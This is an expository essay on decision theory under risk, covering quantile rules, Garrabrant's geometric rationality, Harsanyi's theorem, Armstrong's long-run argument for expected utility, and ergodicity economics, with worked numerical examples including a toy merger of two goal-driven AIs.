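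A median agent never carries an umbrella in this problem, although it gets wet 40 per cent of the time. Other quantiles give other answers:

| Value of τ | Best policy or policies |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Always carry |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | Always carry, follow |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.4 | Always carry, follow, defy |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | Never carry |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | Never carry, follow |
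| Above 0.9 | Never carry, follow, defy |

Neither a quantile rule nor utility mass ever makes following the barometer the only best policy. Compared with always carrying the umbrella, following the barometer accepts a 10 per cent chance of getting wet in return for a 50 per cent chance of staying dry without the umbrella. No quantile rule can compare those two chances, because each depends on a single point in the distribution. With utility mass, always carrying is best if the threshold is carrying the umbrella, and never carrying is best if the threshold is staying dry without it.

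The ties also show that quantile rules respect dominance only in a weak sense. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that expected and quantile utility maximisation both respect weak stochastic dominance, meaning neither strictly prefers a dominated lottery. But when τ is 0.35, the agent is indifferent between following the barometer and defying it, so it could choose the dominated policy. A designer could fix this by using dominance to break ties.

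Quantile rules ignore a lot of information, but they work where averages fail. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) observes that expected utility is not well defined if utilities are unbounded and extreme values are too likely, whereas a quantile is always well defined. Rostek adds that quantiles suit outcomes such as careers or letter grades. People can rank these outcomes but may have no basis for saying how far apart they are.

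The lottery method that placed coffee at 0.6 doesn't produce useful utilities for a median agent. Such an agent prefers coffee to a gamble that gives tea with a 50 per cent chance and milk otherwise, but prefers the gamble when the chance of tea is 51 per cent. It switches at the same point for juice or any other drink ranked between milk and tea. It is also never indifferent between the drink and the gamble, because the gamble's median jumps from milk to tea.

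The median agent violates independence as well. It prefers a 60 per cent chance of tea, otherwise milk, to coffee for certain. Now suppose the agent has only a 60 per cent chance of getting the option it chooses, and otherwise gets milk. The first option then gives a 36 per cent chance of tea, so its median is milk, and the second gives a 60 per cent chance of coffee, so its median is coffee. The agent's preference reverses, so it avoids money pumps only if it is resolute.

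An agent has few other ordinal rules to choose from. Rostek reports a result by the economist Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only ordinal rules that respect weak first-order stochastic dominance. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) describes a related result for agents without ordinary probabilities, whose rules are "Choquet quantiles", which replace probabilities with weights that needn't add up in the usual way.

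The 2024 paper's result about preferences assumes that numbers can represent the ranking of options. Without this assumption, an agent could follow another ordinal rule. It could always choose the lottery with the lowest chance of the worst outcome, then break ties by the lowest chance of the next worst, and so on. This agent satisfies independence and strictly prefers every dominant lottery, and its choices depend only on the order of the outcomes. Like the drinker who wouldn't accept any chance of milk, it violates continuity. The succession theorem covers lexicographic agents like this one, so it would choose a successor like itself. Independence and stability are therefore not enough to make an agent compare the gaps between outcomes. The agent must also be willing to accept some small chance of a worse outcome for a large enough chance of a better one.

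### Probabilities without cardinal utilities

Rostek starts, as Savage did, from preferences among actions with uncertain results, but replaces his central axiom with one that requires every action to have a "pivotal event", in which it produces a particular "pivotal" outcome. Changing the other outcomes doesn't affect the agent's preferences, provided that no better outcome becomes worse than the pivotal one and no worse outcome becomes better than it. Suppose a median agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and an action gives a 30 per cent chance of milk, 40 per cent of coffee and 30 per cent of tea. The pivotal event is getting coffee, so replacing milk with something much worse leaves the action just as attractive.

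This axiom and four others hold together exactly when the agent maximises the τ-quantile of utility for some τ. The agent's preferences determine τ and, if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's probabilities. Any strictly increasing transformation of the utility function represents the same preferences.

To find which of two events an agent thinks more likely, Savage asks which it would rather bet on. This doesn't work for a median agent that thinks one event has a 30 per cent chance and the other a 20 per cent chance, because the median result of either bet is to lose. Rostek therefore adds a third event to each, one that doesn't overlap with either. If the third event has a 25 per cent chance, the combined chances are 55 and 45 per cent. The median result is now to win the first bet and lose the second, so the agent's choice reveals which original event it thinks more likely. Repeating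 this with many small events gives exact probabilities, which is why Rostek needs infinitely many states, as Savage did.

For maximin, the method can't determine exact probabilities, since the agent's choices depend only on what is possible. Rostek also warns against using the quantile framework where the spread of outcomes matters, because it gives the agent no general reason to diversify. In her model of fairly priced drug insurance, all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers buy full coverage when it is available, but the only quantile maximisers who do so are those who look at the worst outcome.

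### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant's alternative to expected utility requires cardinal utilities and more. His geometric rationality applies to an agent made up of several parts, such as a married couple or a person with competing aims. Each part has a utility function ranging from 0 to 1 and calculates its own expected utility for a lottery. The agent then takes the geometric average of these expected utilities. With two equally important parts, this is the square root of their product, so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher product. With only one part, the agent maximises expected utility.

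In Garrabrant's main example, Alice and Bob are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job offer in California. They estimate the chance of an offer at 80 per cent and have decided to move there if he gets one. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit the example.

| City | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
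| Boston | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

If there were no prospect of a job in California, Boston would beat Atlanta. But with an 80 per cent chance of California, the couple compares two policies:

| If there is no offer | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Atlanta | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 | 0.319 |
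| Move to Boston | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.288 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. Bob does very well in most of the possibilities, so the couple chooses what Alice prefers in the rest. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between them, which violates independence. With these numbers, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of an offer is above 31.25 per cent.

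Suppose the offer to Garrabrant's updateless couple falls through, and a seller then asks them for a penny to let them move to Boston instead. They refuse, because their preference for fairness also covers possibilities that did not occur.

The couple can also prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, flipping a fair coin between them gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, for a product of 0.25, slightly better than Boston's 0.24. Quantile and risk-weighted rules never do this when the prizes are sure outcomes, because they always score a lottery between its worst prize and its best.

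The product fails the order-preserving test. If Bob's utility for Atlanta rises from 0.2 to 0.4, his ranking of the cities is unchanged, but Atlanta's product rises to 0.28, which is higher than Boston's. The product also fails a weaker test that expected utility passes. The zero and unit of each person's cardinal scale are arbitrary, so if cardinal utility is enough, changing them should not affect the result. The next table compares the product with the sum of the two utilities.

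| Change to Bob's utilities | Product for Atlanta and Boston | Choice by product | Sum for Atlanta and Boston | Choice by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 and 0.24 | Boston | 0.9 and 1.1 | Boston |
| Add 1 to each | 0.84 and 0.54 | Atlanta | 1.9 and 2.1 | Boston |
| Divide each by 10 | 0.014 and 0.024 | Boston | 0.72 and 0.38 | Atlanta |

The product needs a fixed zero for each person, and the sum needs a common unit. Alice's and Bob's separate preferences determine neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who rank three holidays alike and are indifferent between the same gambles. One may love the top-ranked holiday, while the other may think it only the least bad of the three.

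One way to set each person's zero, taken from bargaining theory, is to use what they would get if they failed to agree. The product then measures their gains from agreement. Garrabrant has said that his definition is closer to this kind of bargaining than to a theory of betting. But what would happen without an agreement depends on the couple's situation, and Bob's ranking of lotteries over cities doesn't reveal it.

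### Merging two AIs

Wei Dai had earlier described a case in which two agents that maximise expected utility might agree to merge only if the merged agent does not maximise expected utility. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both would fail if they fought a destructive war or divided the universe evenly.

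The obvious plan is to build a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. Suppose it would have a 95 per cent chance of success pursuing paperclips and a 90 per cent chance pursuing staples.

| Plan of the merged AI | Chance for paperclips | Chance for staples | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue paperclips | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Pursue staples | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.925 | 0.214 |

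A merged AI that maximises the sum is certain to pursue paperclips, so the staple AI, foreseeing this, refuses to merge. Dai argues that the staple AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success. The merged AI would have to prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to either result, which an expected utility maximiser can't do if outcomes differ only in which AI succeeds. The product rule favours a fair coin here, whatever the two AIs' relative chances of success.

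The best weighting of the coin depends on where we set the zero of each AI's utility. A reader asked why the AIs should insist on nearly equal chances if one of them is more likely to win a war. Suppose that without a merger the paperclip AI would have a 50 per cent chance of success and the staple AI 20 per cent. The paperclip AI would refuse a fair coin, because its chance would fall to 47.5 per cent. If we set each AI's zero at what it would get without a merger, the product of their gains is highest when the coin comes up paperclips about 65 per cent of the time. The paperclip AI then has about a 62 per cent chance of success and the staple AI about 31 per cent, so both gain.

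Another reader suggested that the two AIs toss a coin they both trust and then build an ordinary AI that pursues only the winner's goal. This gives each of them a fair chance, and the AI they build maximises expected utility. Only their agreement before the toss then violates independence. The loser has to keep to the agreement, which is easier if both AIs give up their resources before anyone sees the coin.

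Economies may be a larger example of the same kind. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests that an economy is a fairly stable optimiser that violates independence. It credits Garrabrant with the observation that someone who cares greatly about some event may spend money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, that person has less money and influence, so what the economy produces then depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. The essay calls economies only a possible example, since no known mathematics explains how one would protect itself against armies, thieves or people who hack its central bank.

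### Objections to the product rule

One critic of the Alice and Bob example would include the job offer in the outcomes. "Atlanta without an offer" could then have a different utility from "Atlanta with an offer", so the couple might satisfy independence. This critic finds it strange that what the couple wants depends on its own probabilities rather than facts about the world.

The proposed facts aren't enough to explain the couple's choices. If the chance of an offer had been 20 per cent, the products would have been 0.223 for the Atlanta fallback and 0.252 for Boston, so Boston would have been better. In both this case and the original, the couple ends up with no offer and a choice between the same two cities. The outcomes would differ only if they included how likely the offer had been. A theorist can add this, but then the couple's utilities depend on probabilities.

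Others think Alice and Bob should compensate each other. Making Boston the fallback instead of Atlanta raises Bob's expected utility by 0.12 and lowers Alice's by 0.08. If Bob could then give Alice something that lowered his expected utility by 0.1 and raised hers by 0.1, he would have 0.86 and she would have 0.40. Both would do better than under the Atlanta plan, so that plan looks wasteful.

Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum at that rate, and then one should compensate the other. The product rule gives the same advice, since a larger total can be divided to produce a larger product. He chose a big decision as his example because there might be nothing Bob could offer that would make up for living in the wrong city for life. The objection therefore limits the cases where the product rule makes a difference, but doesn't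 refute it.

The most general objection uses a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For Alice and Bob, each lottery gives a pair of expected utilities. The group is indifferent between lotteries with the same pair, so its own expected utility depends only on those two numbers. Mixing two lotteries averages their pairs and must average the group's expected utilities in the same way, which is possible only if the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the two numbers, plus an arbitrary constant.

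Critics conclude from Harsanyi's theorem that the product is useful for settling disputes but doesn't describe a rational agent's preferences. However, the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, the axiom Garrabrant rejects. The product meets Harsanyi's other main condition, and it also ranks one lottery above another whenever the first gives everyone a higher expected utility. Garrabrant asks why someone who denies that a couple can have preferences should think that Bob can, since Bob also has conflicting aims. A critic could answer that Bob's aims don't have claims to fair treatment as people do. That is a good reason to doubt the rule for a single person, but it doesn't apply to couples or merged AIs.

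In a single decision, the sum and the product differ less than this dispute suggests. If the couple can randomise freely among its policies, the policy with the highest product also has the highest weighted sum for a particular choice of weights. Each person's weight is one divided by their expected utility under that policy. A small change raises the product only if one person's proportional gain exceeds the other's proportional loss, and these weights turn gains and losses into proportions.

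For the choice of fallback in the original example, Bob's weight is 1/0.84 and Alice's is 1/0.38, which gives Atlanta a score of 2.08 and Boston 1.74. The couple could leave that choice to a successor that maximises expected utility with these weights, and it would pick Atlanta even after the offer fell through. A different chance of an offer would have required different weights. To find the weights, the couple first has to identify the policy with the highest product, so they still need both people's cardinal utilities and a zero point for each.

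## Does facing many gambles make expected utility unavoidable?

An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the gambles it will ever face, so its attitude to risk applies to their combined result. This protects it from money pumps, but may also make it behave much like an expected utility maximizer. Armstrong (2009) argues in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* that an agent that judges many gambles together will act nearly as if only the gambles' means mattered, even if it rejects independence.

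### Why the mean takes over

Suppose an agent wins $110 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. The bet gains $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $105. If the agent takes many such bets on separate coins, the expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number.

| Number of bets | Mean total | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Chance of losing money overall |
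|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $105 | 21 | 50% |
| 100 | $500 | $1,050 | 2.1 | 31% |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $10,500 | 0.21 | About one in a million |

The risk-weighted agent from the previous section, with utility proportional to money and *r*(*p*) = *p*², values one bet at −$47.50 and refuses it. It values 10,000 bets at about $44,100, only 12 per cent below their combined expected value, and it prefers taking all the bets to taking none when there are at least 141.

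Armstrong's general argument replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The "standard deviation bound" requires that for any small fraction ε there is some δ such that the agent prefers every gamble with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a sure gain of (1 − ε)μ. In other words, a gamble with a small enough spread relative to its mean is almost as good as receiving the mean for certain. Under the second condition, "not risk loving", the agent never prefers a gamble with a positive mean to receiving that mean for certain. The proof has four steps.

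1. Someone offers the agent *n* independent gambles, each with mean β and a standard deviation below some fixed *K*. Their total has mean *n*β and a standard deviation below *K*√*n*.
2. When *n* is large enough, *K*√*n* is less than δ*n*β. By the standard deviation bound, taking every gamble is better than a sure gain of (1 − ε)*n*β.
3. If the agent refuses more than a fraction ε of the gambles, the rest have a total mean below (1 − ε)*n*β. Since the agent is not risk loving, they are worth no more to it than that mean for certain.
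4. Taking every gamble is therefore better than refusing more than a fraction ε of them.

Armstrong extends this to gambles with different means, provided every mean is above some fixed positive value. The agent must then accept gambles whose means add up to nearly all of the total mean on offer.

The gambles must be independent. If all 10,000 bets depended on the same toss, the standard deviation of the total would still be 21 times the mean. Their spread must also be limited, because a single bet to win $110 million or lose $100 million would outweigh the other 10,000. The payoffs must also add together. Even when these conditions hold, the argument has little bearing on a choice like Allais's, where someone decides once about a sum far larger than any other they will ever gamble for.

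The standard deviation bound also excludes some agents, such as one that looks only at the worst outcome. That agent refuses any number of these bets, since 10,000 of them could lose $1 million. An agent that ranks gambles by their median meets the bound, because a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. It can be risk loving in Armstrong's sense, but it takes the 10,000 bets, whose median total is a gain of $50,000. It uses only the order of the totals, so it can act as if the mean mattered without having cardinal utilities.

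### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma, who retells the story in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, notes that the hundred bets together gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of losing money.

In 1963 Samuelson argued that no expected utility maximiser could have these preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Suppose the colleague has played 99 bets. However much he has by then, he would rather stop than play again, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on, so he prefers no bets to 100. The argument fails if he would accept the bet at some levels of wealth, and Stephen Ross later showed that an expected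 utility maximiser can then refuse one bet and accept the series.

Samuelson's result is consistent with Armstrong's, because an agent that refuses every series breaks the standard deviation bound for money. A long enough series has a tiny spread relative to its mean, yet the agent still values it at less than zero. Few people have preferences like that. Thoma cites a calculation by Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, would turn down an even bet to lose $10 or win $11. This person must also turn down every even bet that could lose $100, however large the prize.

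Risk-weighted utility seems to explain the colleague's choices better. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², he values one bet at −$25, accepts any series of three or more, and values a hundred at over $4,000. But Thoma argues that a resolute agent who expects many such bets in life should evaluate them all together when the first one arrives, and so should accept it. The theory then recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility and no longer justifies ordinary caution about small bets. An agent could avoid this by considering each bet alone, but then its choices would depend on how it happened to frame them, and the risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, looking at a whole series of moral decisions, would prefer to maximise expected value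 every time.

Thoma's argument is especially strong for an updateless agent, which cannot consider each bet alone. If its prior makes a long run of small independent bets likely, its policy has to cover them together.

### A risky life and a safe million

An agent's other risks can have a similar effect on a single choice. Thoma and Weisberg point out in *Risk writ large* (2017) that risk-weighted utility depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with equal chances. Its risk-weighted utility is 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are merged into one and assigned their risk-weighted value of 1/4, the total drops to 4/9. Expected utility avoids this problem because replacing several outcomes with their average leaves the overall average unchanged. Buchak therefore says that agents should apply her theory to final outcomes, which include everything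 they care about.

But over a whole life, even a guaranteed $1 million doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because illness or a lawsuit could cancel its benefits. Thoma and Weisberg represent the rest of life as a normal distribution of utility with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million adds 1 and $5 million adds 2. They then evaluate a version of Allais's gambles with and without this distribution.

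| Gamble | Score alone | Score within a life |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.012 | −0.079 |

When the agent considers each choice on its own, it shows the Allais pattern, preferring the sure million in the top pair and the chance of $5 million in the bottom pair. When it considers each choice as part of a lifetime of gambles, it prefers the riskier gamble in both pairs, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities does.

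A standard deviation of 0.2 is small, and implies near certainty that life without the million will turn out worse than one would normally expect with it. A standard deviation of 0.1 restores the Allais pattern with a slightly more cautious risk function, but Thoma and Weisberg find that degree of confidence about life absurd. Buchak (2017) defends her theory against them in *Replies to Commentators*. Thoma and Weisberg's result doesn't change the theory's logic, since the agent still violates independence and would show it in some other choice. But it suggests that these violations may rarely affect an agent that thinks about its whole life.

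### Noise that makes the higher mean dominate

Background risk can have an even stronger effect, and it affects many theories at once. Suppose an agent is unsure how much other wealth it will have. The bet to win $110 or lose $100 brings its total up to at least $5,000 if its other wealth is in the $110 just below $5,000 and it wins, and takes its total below $5,000 if its other wealth is in the $100 just above and it loses. If the chances are spread evenly enough, its other wealth is more likely to fall in the wider $110 range, so taking the bet improves its chance of finishing with at least $5,000. If the same is true of every other target, taking the bet stochastically dominates refusing it.

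Targets far below the agent's likely wealth cause the difficulty, because the lower band there is in a thinner part of the distribution. A normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so it fails for low enough targets. A Laplace distribution thins out at a constant rate, and one with a standard deviation of $1,600 is wide enough for this bet.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if two gambles have different finite means, adding some independent noise to both makes the one with the higher mean dominate the other. For an even bet to win $12 or lose $10, they construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525, which is normal with 99 per cent probability and has heavier tails otherwise. Any agent that faces this noise and respects dominance must take the bet, whatever its theory of risk.

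This is compatible with Samuelson's result, even though an agent that refuses a bet at every level of wealth should also refuse it when unsure of its wealth. If the noise is heavy enough to make the bet dominant, such an agent has an expected utility of minus infinity whether or not it bets, so expected utility can't rank the two options.

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes dominance as a complete theory of choice, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates. This alone would permit both extreme risk-taking and extreme caution. But Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world must be very unsure how much there is already. He considers an act that causes one death with probability one half and saves two lives with probability *p*. The act has a higher expected value than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25. If the agent's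 uncertainty about the existing total follows a Laplace distribution, with 95 per cent of the probability within 500 lives of its centre, the act dominates doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.25226.

Tarsney's rule departs from maximising expected value when everything depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Repeatedly halving the probability of a prize and doubling its size leaves the expected value unchanged, but the gamble eventually stops being dominant, and the agent may then decline it. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because maximising expected value can require giving up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

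### What has to add up

All these arguments start from a quantity that can be added. Armstrong says that one must choose a utility function in advance, since a gamble has no mean or standard deviation until its outcomes have numbers. Thoma and Weisberg assign utilities to the prizes and add the utility of the rest of life. Pomatto and colleagues add sums of money, and they also rely on addition to prove that the mean is the only way to value gambles that respects dominance, values a sure dollar at one dollar, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values.

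Suppose that on each of 10,000 days the drinker can have coffee or toss a fair coin for tea or milk. Always tossing gives about 5,000 teas and 5,000 milks. The drinker's ranking of the three drinks doesn't determine whether that is better than 10,000 coffees, and adding more days doesn't change this.

But the drinker may have a ranking of such collections. Suppose 10,000 coffees are exactly as good as 6,000 teas and 4,000 milks, and each drink contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Coffee then has a value of 0.6 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1. This scale comes from comparing collections received for certain, so the long run didn't create it. The long run does give the drinker a reason to follow the scale when gambling, by choosing a gamble between tea and milk over coffee whenever the chance of tea is above 60 per cent.

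Tarsney assumes that a total payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's choice and a background part. He notes that his payoff scale could come from a mere ranking of total payoffs if the ranking meets certain axioms. The most important axiom is the kind of separability that Debreu used, applied to parts of a single world instead of mutually exclusive branches. An agent could accept this axiom and still reject separability across branches.

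### When payoffs multiply

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that Armstrong's proof ignores gambles whose payoffs multiply. Suppose a fair coin raises whatever the agent stakes by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. An agent that stakes everything multiplies its wealth by 1.05 per round on average. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its typical growth factor is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95 per round. The results for an agent that starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds are:

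| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| None | $100 | $100 | 0% |

Staking everything has the highest mean only because of a few very unlikely fortunes. Its standard deviation after 100 rounds is about 4,600 times its mean, and the ratio rises with every round, so the standard deviation bound never applies.

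But logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the agent's final wealth is the logarithm of its starting wealth plus one term for each round, and over many rounds the average of those terms settles near a fixed value. Armstrong's reasoning therefore also applies if the utility chosen in advance is the logarithm of wealth. Staking a quarter is then the best choice, because it gives the highest average logarithm. The reasoning works equally well for dollars and for logarithms, so it can't determine which an agent should care about.

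In ergodicity economics, an agent's utility function depends on how its gains accumulate. It is linear in dollars where gains add and logarithmic where they multiply. *On The Independence Axiom* presents this as a stable alternative to expected utility. An agent that follows it sticks to its plan, as a resolute chooser does, so nobody can exploit it. The essay claims that such an agent violates the independence axiom because its utility function depends on its environment. One reader replied that expected utility maximisers also carry out their plans, so sticking to a plan is not evidence that an agent violates the axiom.

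Another reader argued that an agent with a fixed logarithmic utility for final wealth would make all the same choices. It would stake a quarter of its wealth when gains and losses compound, and it would be nearly risk-neutral when they add, because each bet is then small compared with its wealth. Its policy would change with the environment while its utility function stayed the same, and it would satisfy the independence axiom.

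The essay's author answered that the two agents agree only when payoffs multiply. When payoffs add, ergodicity economics prescribes risk neutrality, whereas a logarithmic agent remains risk-averse. The logarithmic agent takes the bet to win $110 or lose $100 only if it has more than $1,100, while the risk-neutral agent takes it at any level of wealth. The reader replied that the logarithmic agent is wiser below $1,100, since a risk-neutral agent with $200 could be broke after two tosses and have nothing left to grow.

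The author is right that the choices differ, but that doesn't show that they violate independence. The agent of ergodicity economics may accept a gamble over its wealth in one environment and refuse a gamble with the same amounts and chances in another. If outcomes are levels of wealth, the agent has no single preference between accepting and refusing that gamble for the axiom to test. The author agrees in a reply, describing the preference as one about both wealth and the process that produces it. If outcomes also included the process, the agent might satisfy independence, though the author thinks this would make the axiom true by definition.

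Another objection is that an agent's wants can't be derived from the process. One reader imagined having a dollar and wanting something that costs two. If the bet with the 40 per cent loss is the only way to make money, staking the dollar is sensible, even though the bet is bad for long-run growth.

The theory may also fail to compare some gambles. A critic noted that no single transformation suits both a gamble whose payoffs add and one whose payoffs multiply. The author replied that one applies a different transformation to each, but the resulting growth rates are in different units. Suppose an agent with $500 can choose between a series of bets that adds $5 per round on average and the series in which it stakes a quarter of its wealth, which typically adds about 0.6 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, the additive series typically leaves the agent with more ($1,000 against about $930),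 but after 200 rounds it leaves the agent with less ($1,500 against about $1,730). The growth rates alone don't determine which series is better, and an updateless agent whose prior includes both kinds of bet needs a way to compare them.

An agent that ranks policies by their median wealth on a fixed date can choose between the two series. It picks the additive series if the date is round 100 and the other series if it is round 200. Over a long run, its choices also largely match those recommended in ergodicity economics. It violates the independence axiom, and its only assumption about final wealth is that more is better.
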